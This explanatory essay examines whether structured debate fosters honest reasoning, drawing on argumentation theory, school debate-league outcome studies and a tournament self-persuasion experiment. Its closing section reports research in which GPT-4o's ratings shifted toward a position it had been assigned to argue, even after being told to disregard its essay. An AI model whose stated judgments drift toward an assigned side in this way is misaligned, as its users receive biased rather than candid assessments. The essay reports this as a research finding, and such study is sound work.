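# Structured Debate as Training for Honest Reasoning, and How It Is Evaluated

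## What a structured debate is and what candour means in one

A structured debate is an exchange between opposing sides under fixed rules about turns, evidence and how it ends. It is a special case of argumentation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines as the activity of producing and exchanging reasons to support claims or to defend and challenge positions. An everyday quarrel is also argumentation, but it has no speaking limits, no requirement to answer questions and no declared winner. Schools and universities run structured debates as contests and as a way of teaching. More recently, AI researchers have borrowed the form, hoping that two AI systems arguing against each other will expose errors that a human could not find alone. Supporters expect the rules to make reasoning more honest and easier to inspect, while critics suspect that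 they mainly make people better at arguing.

### The parts of a format

A debate starts from a motion, a sentence that one side must uphold and the other must attack. ASCD's *Clash The World of Debate* gives the example that public schools should adopt year-round schedules. The proposition team tries to show that the motion is more likely true than false, perhaps by arguing that pupils forget much over a long summer. The opposition team must show why that case is wrong and what harm would follow, and might mention the teachers who take summer jobs to add to their pay. Both teams prepare without knowing which side they will get. In most tournaments, according to Education Next's *Intellectual Combat*, debaters defend each side an equal number of times, a practice Americans call switch-side debate. The assigned side is the position a debater must defend, whatever he or she believes.

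The philosopher Douglas Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, divides the burden of proof, the duty to supply reasons, into two kinds. A global burden lasts from the opening of the dialogue to its close and determines who wins. A local burden arises at a single move, when one speaker challenges a claim and the other has to support it. In Walton's example, Alfred accuses Bob of stealing Kathy's rake and cites a witness. Dana replies that the witness has lied in the past. Alfred ignores this and demands that Dana prove Bob did *not* steal the rake. His attempt to shift his own burden to Dana backfires when Dana answers that Bob has a bill of sale.

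Speakers take turns, usually of fixed length, and many formats add cross-examination, in which one side must answer the other's questions. Some also require disclosure. "Flow" debate is the technical style in which judges track every argument in written notes. Elasky's *“Debate” is not an activity* explains that the affirmative side in flow debate must reveal beforehand which proposal it will defend, so that the two sides' arguments address each other.

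A concession is a public admission that the other side's point is right or that one's own is wrong. Tournament debaters also use the word when a team fails to answer an argument, even though the team may not accept it. A writer in the magazine America recalled that in American high-school policy debate, an argument "dropped" in this way counted as true however silly it was. Teams therefore read out arguments at over 300 words a minute, hoping their opponents would not have time to answer them all.

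Debates usually include a summary near the end. In the university tournaments that the economists Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied, the closing opposition speaker must sum up the whole debate from the opposition's point of view and may not add arguments. This differs greatly from a neutral summary, which both sides would accept as a fair account of the dispute. The judge then decides, usually knowing less about the subject than the debaters do. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, Walton (1993) used this third party largely to distinguish debate from what he called critical discussion. Two people in a critical discussion try to resolve their disagreement by giving each other reasons, whereas debaters try to win over an audience or referee, and can do so with arguments that are not very rational. He thought a good debate should come close to a critical discussion,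 though many debates do not.

### Four meanings of honest reasoning

People who argue about whether debate makes people honest are often talking about different things. Suppose a debater has to defend year-round schooling but privately thinks it is a mistake.

If honesty means *sincerity*, asserting only what one believes, she has difficulty being honest as soon as she starts speaking. If it means *admission*, granting points that damage one's case, she can still be honest, for example by agreeing that some teachers would lose their summer pay. *Calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, is separate from both. Someone who sincerely believes that pupils forget a lot over the summer, but calls it certain on the strength of two small studies, is badly calibrated. A head teacher who supports the reform because it would save money, but talks only about forgetting,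 may believe every sentence and hedge each one properly while withholding his actual reasons.

From here on, candour means saying what one believes, including what hurts one's case, with the confidence one actually has. It is harder to demand that speakers also give their real reasons, because they may not know them. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), cite considerable evidence that when people reason about a conclusion they reached by intuition, they tend to rationalise it rather than correct it.

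A rule can affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, compulsory questions will probably produce more admissions but won't make anybody more sincere.

### Commitment stores

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin devised a dialogue system that holds speakers to what they say without anyone having to know what they think. Each speaker has a commitment store, a running public list of statements. By Hamblin's definition, which Walton quotes, a speaker is committed to a statement when they make it, agree to it when someone else makes it, or make or agree to other statements "from which it clearly follows".

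A speaker adds a statement to the list by asserting it and withdraws one by saying "No commitment A." A speaker who asks "Why A?" is requesting an argument for A, though the other speaker may instead withdraw A or simply reassert it. When a speaker has become committed to both A and its denial, the other can say "Resolve A" to ask where he or she stands. In the following six lines, the opposition in the school-calendar debate uses two ordinary questions to reach "Resolve A."

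| Line | Move | Proposition's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The proposition asserts that no teacher would lose income under the new schedule (P). | P |
| 2 | The opposition asks whether some teachers earn money from summer jobs (Q). | P |
| 3 | The proposition agrees. | P, Q |
| 4 | The opposition asks whether the schedule would end those jobs with nothing to replace the pay (R). | P, Q |
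| 5 | The proposition agrees. | P, Q, R, and therefore also not-P |
| 6 | The opposition asks the proposition to resolve P. | P and not-P, until the proposition answers |

Lines 3 and 5 together entail that some teachers would lose income, though line 3 looked harmless by itself. The proposition must therefore withdraw one of its statements. The easiest option is to withdraw P and argue that the gain to pupils outweighs the loss to teachers. It could instead withdraw R and claim that shorter breaks would still leave room for paid work, but then it would have to support that claim. Either way, the proposition can still defend the motion. It gives up only an overclaim, and the audience learns of a loss that the proposition had denied in its opening assertion.

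Nobody needed to know what the proposition's speaker believed. In his 1993 paper, Walton likened a Hamblin store to a persona, a profile that others reconstruct from what a participant says and does. The store is therefore useful for assessing admission but useless for assessing sincerity. It also does little to assess calibration, because in Hamblin's simple version a statement is either on the list or off it, with no way to mark it as probable.

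It also has a loophole, because in one of Hamblin's games a speaker could answer "no commitment" to every question. Walton closed it by adding a hidden set of "dark-side" commitments, which a player holds but has not openly admitted. If a player denies being committed to A while A is in the hidden set, A moves at once into the public set, where the opponent can use it as a premise. Someone can write down the hidden set in advance in a formal game, but real people have to infer each other's. For example, a wife has to infer her husband's commitments when he has often lectured her on family values but stays in a business meeting while their daughter is ill at day care.

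Debate rules also have to deal with retraction. Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe worked on this in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which combined Hamblin's permissive style of dialogue with the stricter logical tradition of the Lorenzen school. Krabbe (1999) noted that people in a serious discussion generally dislike it when the other party goes back on a statement. Rules on retraction are awkward to design because speakers who can retract without penalty aren't bound by their commitments, while speakers who would lose the debate by retracting will avoid admitting anything in the first place.

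### Exposure or concealment

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for opposition in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that someone who knows only his own side of a question knows little even of that, because he has never had to answer the reasons against it. On this view, rules that guarantee a reply expose weak reasons.

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber gave the idea a psychological basis with their argumentative theory of reasoning. People depend heavily on what others tell them and risk being misled. Arguments help because they let listeners check claims they would not accept on trust. Mercier and Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate arguments. If so, we would expect people to look mostly for reasons that support their own side (confirmation bias), but to be fairly good at judging other people's reasons when they care about the answer.

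Their most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. A typical version shows four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asks which ones a person must turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel, there is an even number on the back". Most people forget to turn over the card with the odd number. About 10% of people solve the task alone, but the success rate reached 80% when participants worked in groups. Transcripts show that most participants gave up their first answer only after thorough persuasion, rather than just copying the cleverest member.

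This supports debate less directly than it seems to. The puzzle has a provably correct answer, and the members of those groups could change their minds whenever they liked, which a debater with an assigned side cannot do. According to the theory, skilled arguers look for support rather than truth, so any gain in accuracy has to come from listeners who are free to be convinced. *What is the Function of Reasoning* criticises the theory's evolutionary account. It argues that Mercier and Sperber never properly showed that you benefit from making others believe what you already believe, and that in fact you do not. Even if this objection is right, it does not undermine the result with the cards.

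The contrary expectation is based on incentives. A debater who admits a damaging point helps the opponent, and gets nothing in return if the judge rewards only victory. The philosopher Jonathan Ellis and the law student Francesca Hovagimian made a charge of this kind in the *New York Times* in 2019. According to the summary in Oxford Political Review's *In Defense of Debate* (2019), they claimed that students who must argue either side will do whatever it takes to win, and come to value strategy over truth.

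Even without a prize, things can go wrong. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, modelled two debaters who hold views on a handful of propositions. Three propositions, each true or false, give eight possible positions. The argument "p, therefore q" eliminates every position on which p is true and q false, and a debater whose position disappears moves to the nearest one left. Each debater's payoff is

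u = w·v − d

where v is the number of true beliefs at the end, d counts the changes of mind along the way, and w is the weight the debater gives to truth. "Bold" debaters argue from things one person accepts to something that the same person rejects, which forces a change of mind on anyone who is not already right. Debates with at least one bold participant tended to end with the most accurate beliefs. "Conservative" arguments always leave at least one debater undisturbed, and two conservative debaters did much worse.

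Each debater would prefer the other to do the unsettling work. For many values of w, the debaters settle on less productive strategies than would suit them both, and raising w, so that they care more about truth, sometimes makes the outcome worse. The model describes idealised agents, not people, but it gives reason to doubt that debate works whenever everyone means well.

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes holds that whether an argument should be adversarial or cooperative depends on external conditions, above all on how far the parties' interests already conflict or converge. In a tournament, the organisers create much of that conflict through the scoring rule.

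### The dispute over assigned sides

American debate coaches have argued since the 1950s about whether it is dishonest to defend a position one does not hold. Greene and Hicks, in *Debating Conviction*, trace the dispute to the 1954–55 college season, when the topic was whether the United States should recognise the communist government of China. The military academies at West Point and Annapolis and a group of teachers' colleges refused to debate it. Some people feared that arguing for recognition would make students more open to communist propaganda, and at least one debate director worried that investigators might take the students for sympathisers.

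Richard Murphy raised the specifically ethical objection in 1957. He held that debate is a form of public speaking and that a "public statement is a public commitment", so requiring students to speak on both sides made them break that norm in order to take part. His opponents answered that a debate round is more like a laboratory, a safe place to try out arguments and beliefs. Dennis Day went further in 1966. He argued that democracy had more to fear from too much conviction than from too little, and that students who learn to voice convictions they do not share transfer their loyalty from their own opinions to debate as a way of making decisions.

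In their 2005 article "Lost Convictions", Greene and Hicks examined that transfer critically, connecting it to Cold War liberalism, which held up free speech as proof of American exceptionalism, and to the detached manner an educated class uses to assert its objectivity. English and colleagues replied in 2007 that debating both sides breaks down "us versus them" thinking and protects against fundamentalism. Greene and Hicks responded that this treats conviction and fundamentalism as the same thing, and denied ever arguing that debaters should speak only from conviction. Teams nevertheless quoted the article in rounds to argue against switch-side debate, so The 3NR collected replies to it in *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*.

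I think part of Murphy's charge can be answered. When everyone in the room knows that the organisers assigned the sides, nobody takes a speech for the motion as a statement of the speaker's beliefs, so it deceives nobody about them. This defence covers only the choice of side. A debater who misquotes a study, or claims more certainty than the evidence allows, still misleads the judge. Mill also gives switch-side debate less support than its defenders might wish, because he wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them.

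Some critics object to the detachment itself. Lawrence Grandpre, whose work Greene and Hicks discuss, argues that debaters treat black suffering as a reason for or against a policy, and so as a means of winning, instead of as a reality they must engage with. A related question is whether a topic about slavery would require someone to defend slavery. The coach in the University of Georgia's *The Project and Switch Side Debate* answers that switching sides means more than arguing both ends of a good-or-bad question, because an issue can have more than two sides.

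Most of the recent defences concern what students learn. Litan (2020), in *Improving Education and Healing America through Debate-Centered Education*, ranks the ability to argue both sides as perhaps the most important skill that debate develops. Steiner and Panetta (2021) answer Ellis and Hovagimian by stressing the research that policy debate demands, which they say teaches students to evaluate evidence in public controversies. Ellis and Hovagimian had also complained that debaters never deliberate about their own beliefs. Ethics Unwrapped's *Debating Debate* replies that debaters know exactly what they believe after a season of defending every argument on both sides. That may be true, but a student can know what she believes and still have spent the season practising how to keep it out of her speeches. Some debaters also come to believe whatever they have to argue, and for them even the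 self-knowledge is in doubt.

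## School debate leagues and what their results show

Most of the large studies of debaters come from American city schools, where researchers can match tournament records with test scores. Students there usually compete in policy debate, in which pairs argue over what the government should do.

### A round and a season

Policy debaters spend a whole school year on one topic. For 2026–27 it is whether the federal government should establish national health insurance. That topic beat nuclear weapons by 23 votes to 8 in the final ballot, according to NFHS (2026), the federation of state high-school associations. With a topic this broad, the affirmative team chooses its own plan. Education Week (2008) described a Chicago student competing in the semi-final of the first national championship for urban leagues. She had eight minutes to argue for more public-health aid to sub-Saharan Africa, and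 her plan was to lift a rule that denied aid to organisations that might have abortion-related activities. She gulped for breath between runs of words that few outsiders could follow.

NCFCA's *Team Policy Speaking Order and Times* gives the format of a round in this Christian debate league. Each of the four debaters gives an eight-minute "constructive" speech, and an opponent then questions the speaker for three minutes. Shorter rebuttals follow. Suppose the affirmative proposes extending Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to everyone. If its speaker admits under questioning that taxes would rise, the next negative speech can build on that admission, as in Hamblin's game. Debaters track such points by hand, and Education Next's *Making the Case for Student Debate Leagues* describes a lesson in using shorthand and arrows to show which point answers which.

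The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Event Rules Manual* (2022) expects debaters to "use and interpret evidence, evidence rules, and procedures in good faith". This rule requires students to handle their sources honestly, but it doesn't require them to believe the case they argue.

The Chicago league holds no tryouts and starts the year with a week-long workshop, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database that rates social programmes. Students then practise for three to five hours a week and can attend six to eight tournaments, each with four to six 90-minute rounds before the knockout stage. Judges assess the speakers' research and persuasiveness. Students later review the judges' ballots to see what to improve, so they have a strong incentive to practise whatever judges reward.

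### Boston debaters compared with themselves

*Resolved* (Schueler and Larned, 2024), the strongest of the school studies, covers the 3,515 students who debated in the Boston league between 2007–08 and 2016–17. The typical debater joined in ninth grade, at about 14, and most stayed for only one year. About 82% of students at the schools with teams qualified for free or reduced-price lunches.

Students who joined debate at those schools already had better reading scores and attendance than classmates who never joined, though they were also more likely to be poor. In a simple comparison of the two groups, advantages that debaters already had would therefore look like effects of debate.

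Schueler and Larned dealt with this by comparing each student with himself or herself, in years with debate and years without. In simplified form, the model is

score(i, t) = a(i) + b·D(i, t) + e(i, t)

where a(i) is student i's own usual level, D is 1 in a year when the student debates and 0 in other years, and e is everything else that affects the score that year. The difference between two years of the same student's scores no longer contains a(i). With it go the student's talent, family background and early schooling, including anything that no school record shows. What remains is b, the effect of debating, plus any other change that happened to coincide with it.

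For reading, b was 0.126 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely students' scores spread, and a gain of this size would lift a student from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. Schueler and Larned's working paper, *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going*, equates this gain with 68% of a year's learning, because an average ninth-grader gains about 0.19 standard deviations a year in reading. Students who had left elementary school in the bottom quarter for reading gained most, 0.24 standard deviations compared with 0.10 for the top quarter.

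The gain was 0.10 standard deviations on questions about comprehension and analysis, such as finding the main idea of a passage or the evidence for a claim, and 0.06 on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. One would expect debate to help more with comprehension and analysis. In a press release from the American Educational Research Association, AERA's *Study* (2023), Schueler said the impact was "almost entirely concentrated" in the analytical skills. That is too strong, since the language gain was more than half as large as the analytical gain.

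The maths results serve mainly as a check on the reading results. If students simply joined the team in years when they were working harder at everything, their maths scores should have risen about as much as their reading scores. The maths gain was 0.059, less than half the reading gain, and Schueler and Larned take this as a sign that selection does not explain their result. But the maths gain is statistically significant in their own figures, even though Litan, Willingham and Schueler (2023), in *How competitive debate can improve public education*, reported no significant effect on maths. A sceptic could attribute the 0.059 to students working harder in general and subtract it from the reading gain, which would leave a reading effect of roughly 0.07.

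The maths check would also miss some causes. Teachers coach the teams, and a gifted English teacher who recruited debaters from her own class would improve their reading in the year they joined but do little for their algebra. Students may also have improved because they moved to a better high school, perhaps one they chose for its debate team. Schueler and Larned tested this by excluding everyone who began in ninth grade, and the results hardly changed. They also note that the effect of debate may be underestimated, because students who leave the team may keep what they learned and so do better in their non-debating years.

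Reading scores were 0.10 standard deviations higher for students who debated for one year and 0.36 higher for those who debated for five, but only 14 students debated for five years. This is limited evidence for the claim, sometimes made in reports of the study, that the benefit grows with time on the team. Litan and colleagues compare the Boston gain with the average reading gain of 0.05 in randomised trials of educational programmes. That comparison needs care because Boston students were not randomly assigned to debate, so the two estimates may not be equally biased. Willingham, one of the study's three authors, also runs the Boston league.

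### Graduation and college

For graduation and college entry, Schueler and Larned compared debaters with students of similar background and earlier test scores at schools that had no debate team. They could not compare the same student's debating and non-debating years, because a student finishes high school only once.

| Outcome | Debaters | Similar students at schools without debate |
|---|---|---|
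| Finished high school within five years | 80% | 68% |
| Entered any college within two years of expected graduation | 53% | 41% |

Most of the increase in college enrollment was at four-year institutions. Among students with the weakest early reading scores, debaters were 16 percentage points more likely to graduate and about 20 points more likely to go to college.

These effects are much larger than one would expect from a club that most members attended for a year, and the comparison behind them is weaker. Using students at other schools avoids comparing debaters with classmates who had the chance to join and declined. Some students at a school without a team would have given up their evenings and weekends to debate, but many would not, and the records don't distinguish between them. Debaters were all willing to do so, and if that willingness also helps students finish school, the comparison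 wrongly attributes its effect to debate. Schueler and Larned concede that selection could account for "some or all" of the effect on college entry.

Another limitation is that every student in the study volunteered, so the reading result can't be used to predict what would happen if a school made debate compulsory. Litan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that debate as a classroom teaching method had not yet received the same statistical scrutiny. Psychologists have, however, run experiments on a more cooperative classroom format that ends in a joint summary.

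### Chicago and Houston

The Chicago studies came earlier and compared students within the same schools. Mezuk (2009), in *Urban Debate and High School Educational Outcomes for African American Males*, found that black male debaters were 70% more likely to graduate than non-debaters, after controlling for eighth-grade test scores and grades. The study included about 12,000 students, of whom about 2,500 were debaters, counting anyone who had entered at least one tournament. Cavanagh (2009) reported in *Student Debates Linked to Gains in Urban Achievement* that debaters had stronger school records than the others to begin with, though their records were still weak by state standards. Debaters were more likely to meet the college-readiness benchmarks in English and reading on the ACT, a college entrance exam, but not those in science or maths.

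Anderson and Mezuk (2012), in *Participating in a Policy Debate Program and Academic Achievement Among At-risk Adolescents*, reported that debaters of both sexes were 3.1 times more likely to graduate. This figure is probably a ratio of odds, which is what logistic regression, the method used, normally yields. It could be a ratio of graduation rates only if fewer than a third of the other students graduated. If 68% of non-debaters finish school, as in the Boston comparison group, their odds are 68 to 32, or about 2.1 to 1. Multiplying by 3.1 gives about 6.6 to 1, a graduation rate of 87%. Debaters would then be about 1.3 times as likely to graduate, which is still a large difference. In Boston, graduation rates of 80% for debaters and 68% for the comparison group give an odds ratio of only 1.9. The cities differ in many ways, but a higher ratio in Anderson and Mezuk's Chicago study would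 be expected if comparing debaters with classmates who chose not to join allowed more selection bias.

Debaters in the 2012 study also scored higher on all four parts of the ACT, by 1.6 points in reading, 1.4 in English, 1.0 in science and 0.6 in maths, on a scale that runs to 36. This time they were also more likely to reach the science benchmark. Students who debated more scored higher still, which could mean that practice works or that keener students debate more. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Promising" based on this study. It reviewed another Chicago paper by Mezuk and colleagues, from 2011, but left it out of the rating because it did not meet the database's criteria.

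Results from Houston contrast awkwardly with those from Boston. In *Debate Participation Increases College Readiness* (2021), Tomohiro Ko and Briana Mezuk compared 1,145 debaters with 34,643 other students. They used propensity scores, which estimate how likely each student was to join from background and eighth-grade results, to compare debaters with students who had a similar chance of joining. Debaters' grade averages were 0.66 points higher. On the SAT, the other main entrance exam, they led by 57 points in reading and writing and by 52 in maths. If debate works mainly by teaching students to read and weigh difficult texts, a maths advantage nearly as large is hard to explain. It looks more like a general difference between the students who join and those who don't. Propensity scores cannot remove such a difference if it is missing from the records. The published margins of error, about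 two points either way on each SAT section, cover only chance variation. The national association of urban leagues (NAUDL) and the Houston league were partners in the study, according to NAUDL's *The Debate Impact*.

### Where the 44% comes from

Advocates of debate often quote a 44% improvement in critical thinking. The number goes back to a 1999 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Mike Allen and colleagues. They found that communication training correlated with critical thinking at 0.18 in studies that followed students over time and 0.20 in studies that compared groups at one moment.

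The 44% figure comes from the binomial effect size display, a method for making correlations easier to grasp. It assumes that exactly half of all students count as good critical thinkers and that half have had the training. A correlation r then becomes two success rates, 50% plus half of r for trained students and 50% minus half of r for untrained ones. With r = 0.18, the rates are 59% and 41%. Dividing 59 by 41 gives 1.44, so the rate for trained students is 44% higher.

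The 44% figure is the 18-percentage-point difference between two imaginary groups, expressed as a share of the lower percentage, so it does not mean that any student's thinking improved by 44%. The same correlation equals a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, which is respectable and about three times the Boston reading gain. In studies without an untrained comparison group, some of the gain may be what students would have learned anyway.

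The number covers communication teaching in general, not just debate. Of the kinds of training compared, "forensics", the American name for competitive speaking, had the largest effect, but forensics includes more than debate. The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) has rules for original oratory, storytelling and the interpretation of prose as well as for policy debate.

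### Reading well and speaking candidly

Even if debate caused all of these gains, they would be little evidence of candour. A student defending national health insurance might find a careful study showing that her plan would cost twice what she has told the judge. A reading test can show whether she understands the study, but not whether she then corrects her figure, keeps using the old one, or prepares an answer to steer cross-examination away from costs, because all three require the same reading skill. Graduation and college entry are even less direct evidence of candour.

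Schueler and Larned do not claim otherwise. They call for better measures of argumentation and of other abilities that civic life requires, including taking other people's perspectives and telling fact from opinion. Telling fact from opinion is the closest of these to candour, because a speaker who presents an opinion as fact claims more certainty than she has. Perspective-taking is less clearly tied to candour, because a debater who understands why older voters fear losing their present insurance can either answer that fear honestly or exploit it.

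The University of Virginia's *Developing Civic Competencies Through Debate* describes a project, led by Schueler, to run experiments and further comparisons like the Boston one in locations from Boston to Rwanda, and to develop new tests of civic skills. Randomly assigning students to debate programs would deal with the self-selection that affects all the league studies. The listed skills include judging whether evidence is credible, considering other perspectives and speaking persuasively, but not admitting a damaging point.

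The project also values switching sides because participants never know whether an opponent believes what he argues. Researchers who want to know what debaters believe therefore have to ask them outside the contest, as economists have done at university tournaments.

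## Tournament debaters who come to believe their assigned side

Debaters at university tournaments often have to defend a position they had no view on 15 minutes earlier. In *Self-Persuasion*, the economists Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) tested whether debaters come to believe the position they are assigned. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments. The Munich and Rotterdam tournaments were held in person in 2019, and the Amsterdam and London School of Economics tournaments were held online during the pandemic.

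### Random sides and private answers

All four tournaments used the British Parliamentary format, in which two teams of two speak for the motion and two teams against it. Teams have 15 minutes to prepare, without researching the topic. Organisers assign the sides at random, which avoids the self-selection that weakens the school studies. If the two sides hold the same beliefs before the draw and different ones after it, having to argue a side must have caused the difference. Debaters also know that the draw is random, so they have no reason to treat their side as a hint about the right answer.

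Each debater completed a survey before the first motion, then two in every round, one between preparation and the first speech and one right after the debate. This came to 4,854 surveys across 19 motions. A motion regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement illustrates the three outcomes.

For *factual beliefs*, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 Eurobarometer poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks. If true, the statement would help the proposition. Nobody answered the same factual question twice between the first survey and the end of a debate, so debaters could not repeat an earlier answer to look consistent.

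To measure *confidence*, debaters estimated the chance that proposition teams would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Excluding their own debate separates confidence in the case from confidence in their own speaking.

For *donations*, debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, in this case ACT4FreeMovement, which campaigns for EU citizens' right to move. The payout rule discouraged extreme choices because an even split sent 5 euros to each charity, while giving everything to one sent it only 7 euros.

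### Why an honest estimate pays

A debater might give convenient answers just to stay in role, so Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accuracy on the first two outcomes. The chance of winning a cash prize was

w = 1 − (R − r/100)²

where r is the probability that the debater reports, from 0 to 100, and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a debater privately thinks the poll statement is 70% likely to be true, but considers reporting 90 because that suits her side.

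| | Chance of the prize if she reports 70 | Chance of the prize if she reports 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement true | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Statement false | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Overall, given her 70% belief | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Her expected score weights the score in each case by how likely she thinks that case is. The honest report gives 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79, and the exaggerated one gives 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75. Exaggerating raises her score if the statement is true, but lowers it by much more if the statement is false.

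Reporting r out of 100 when the true belief is p, written as a fraction, lowers the chance of winning by (p − r/100)². An honest report therefore always gives the best chance of winning, although a small departure from it lowers that chance very little. Schwardmann and colleagues illustrated this in the debaters' instructions with a belief of 63%. Reporting it truthfully gives a 76.7% chance of winning, while inflating it to 89 gives 69.9%. They acknowledge that economists still disagree about whether people respond to such rules as the theory predicts.

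### How far beliefs moved

On the first day, future proposition and opposition speakers held the same factual beliefs on average, but after 15 minutes of preparation their average beliefs differed.

| Gap between the two sides | After preparation | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10, not statistically significant | 0.20 |

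These gaps compare one side with the other, so a typical debater moved only about half as far. At the online tournaments, the adjudicators, who had no side to argue, answered the same factual questions. On average, they gave claims that favored the proposition a 54.6% probability of being true, compared with 60.5% from proposition debaters and 51.5% from opposition debaters. Both sides had therefore drifted from the neutral view.

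Before the debate, the donation result was positive in person but absent online. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters rushed the donation question, the last and most complicated in the survey.

Debating for an hour did not reliably bring the two sides closer together. The fall in the factual gap could be due to chance, though the study was likely to detect only a fall of half or more. The confidence gap rose by less than the table suggests, because the researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points beforehand. When they repeated the factual questions on the second day of those tournaments, a gap of 4.1 points remained.

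Laboratory studies have found much larger effects. Their participants typically bargain over a fictitious lawsuit, or advise someone to buy a product that earns the adviser a commission. Averaged over all three outcomes, the tournament effect was 21% of the laboratory average. Without the donations, which hardly moved, it would be about 28%. The laboratory average may itself be too high, because striking results are more likely to be published and experimenters can choose topics on which people are easily swayed. Other researchers who repeated one of the lawsuit experiments exactly found about half the original effect. Topics mattered at the tournaments too. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the factual gap was more than three times the average.

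### Stakes, experience and scores

If debaters were just indulging a pleasant belief, more money for accuracy should have made them more careful. At the online tournaments, the prize for each estimate was randomly set at 5 or 50 euros. The factual gap was about the same at both levels. The confidence gap fell from 9.0 points at 5 euros to about 5 points at 50, but the data were too imprecise to rule out chance as the reason for the drop. The published abstract describes the effects as "robust" to the tenfold increase, which fits the factual gap better than the confidence gap.

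The larger prize was also a weak test of whether debaters reported what they believed. A debater who knowingly misreported an estimate by 3.6 points, half the factual gap, would lose about 0.13 percentage points of her chance of winning. That is worth about 6 cents when the prize is 50 euros, and less than one cent when it is 5. The loss would be serious only if the average came from a few debaters who moved a long way. The payments therefore can't by themselves show that debaters believed what they reported. It is more likely that they did because answers were confidential, and the gaps before the debate were nearly the same after excluding the 19% of respondents who had guessed what the researchers were testing.

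Experienced debaters were less prone to the factual bias. The gap was 10.0 points among those with the median years of debating or fewer, and 4.1 points among the rest. Practice may teach people to separate an assigned case from their own view. Alternatively, experienced debaters may know more facts, or people who are persuaded by their own arguments may tend to quit debating. Experience made no difference to the confidence gap.

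The debating community knows about the bias, but knowing that it affects debaters in general evidently does not prevent it. Adjudicators, most of them experienced debaters, predicted a factual gap of 10.5 points at the online tournaments, where the actual gap was 7.8, and their prediction about confidence was almost exactly right.

The way debaters prepare is part of the cause. By the end of the 15 minutes, they had on average nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts this search for supporting reasons. The debaters could have corrected for looking mainly on one side, but they apparently didn't correct enough. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that one-sided arguments account for 44% of the confidence gap but only 14% of the factual gap. Their method assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both a debater's arguments and her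 beliefs, which is hard to check.

Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs fitted their side, even when these were factual beliefs from the first day, which matched the assigned side only by chance. The evidence is weak, since it is significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%. If the advantage is real, a debater benefits from convincing herself. The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel have proposed that people deceive themselves for this kind of benefit, since a speaker who believes her case shows fewer signs of doubt. Confidence might also improve the speech itself. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* examines a theory of this kind by comparing American college debaters' predictions of success with their results. Under that theory, experience should make people's predictions more accurate but not necessarily less biased.

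### Sincere and still biased

Self-persuasion reduces the mismatch between speech and belief that Murphy objected to, but it does so by moving the belief towards the speech.

Suppose a debater thinks the Eurobarometer statement is 50% likely to be true. She is assigned to argue for it, and 15 minutes later she puts it at 54%. If she tells the judge that it is slightly more likely than not, she is being sincere. Appealing to her honesty would not help, because she would also report 54% in private and for money. But she has seen no new poll, and an equally well-informed opponent has meanwhile moved to 46%, so they can't both have become better calibrated. The debaters' estimates were in fact less accurate than the adjudicators', with about a 65% chance of winning the prize compared with 69%, although adjudicators may also have known more.

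The size of the shift matters as much as its direction. If the same debater states flatly that more than 35% of the British respondents took this view, she claims certainty about something she thinks is 54% likely. Self-persuasion accounts for only 4 of the 50 percentage points between her original belief of 50% and the certainty she claims. The other 46 are ordinary overclaiming, which she could correct if the rules gave her a reason to.

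The fears about the 1954 China topic had some basis, because arguing for a position can shift people's beliefs towards it. But there was no sign of wholesale conversion at the tournaments, and debating made participants less divided along political lines. Before a debate, debaters whose politics matched the motion were 4.6 points more inclined than others to believe facts favouring the proposition, and afterwards the difference was 1.4 points.

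Debaters also listened to their opponents. At the online tournaments, the average number of opposing arguments they could give rose from 2.8 before the debate to 3.5 after. Their own side's share of all the arguments they could name fell from 57.0% to 54.5%. These results are the best evidence against the view that debate only entrenches people. They do not fully resolve the worry about bias, because a debater can learn a good opposing argument without giving it enough weight or ever admitting its force in a speech.

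The political gap shrank while the gap between assigned sides did not. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this is because every speech reinforced the assigned side, while many debaters were arguing against their own politics. They add that tournaments are extremely competitive, and that the results may not carry over to discussions in which people are trying to agree.

### Language models with a side to argue

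Researchers can test language models in a similar way, although a model's "belief" here means only the answer it gives when asked. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to disregard the essay and rate him using its broad knowledge. Even when the instructions assigned the essay's position, ratings were 2.0 standard deviations more favourable after positive essays and 1.4 less favourable after negative ones than after a control essay on another subject. When the instructions offered a nominal choice of essay, the shifts were 2.7 and 1.8.

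Those numbers are much larger than the quarter of a standard deviation found among human debaters, but they aren't directly comparable because the units differ. The human figure is measured against the spread of opinion among hundreds of people, while the GPT-4o figure is measured against the spread of one model's repeated answers, which is likely to be much narrower.

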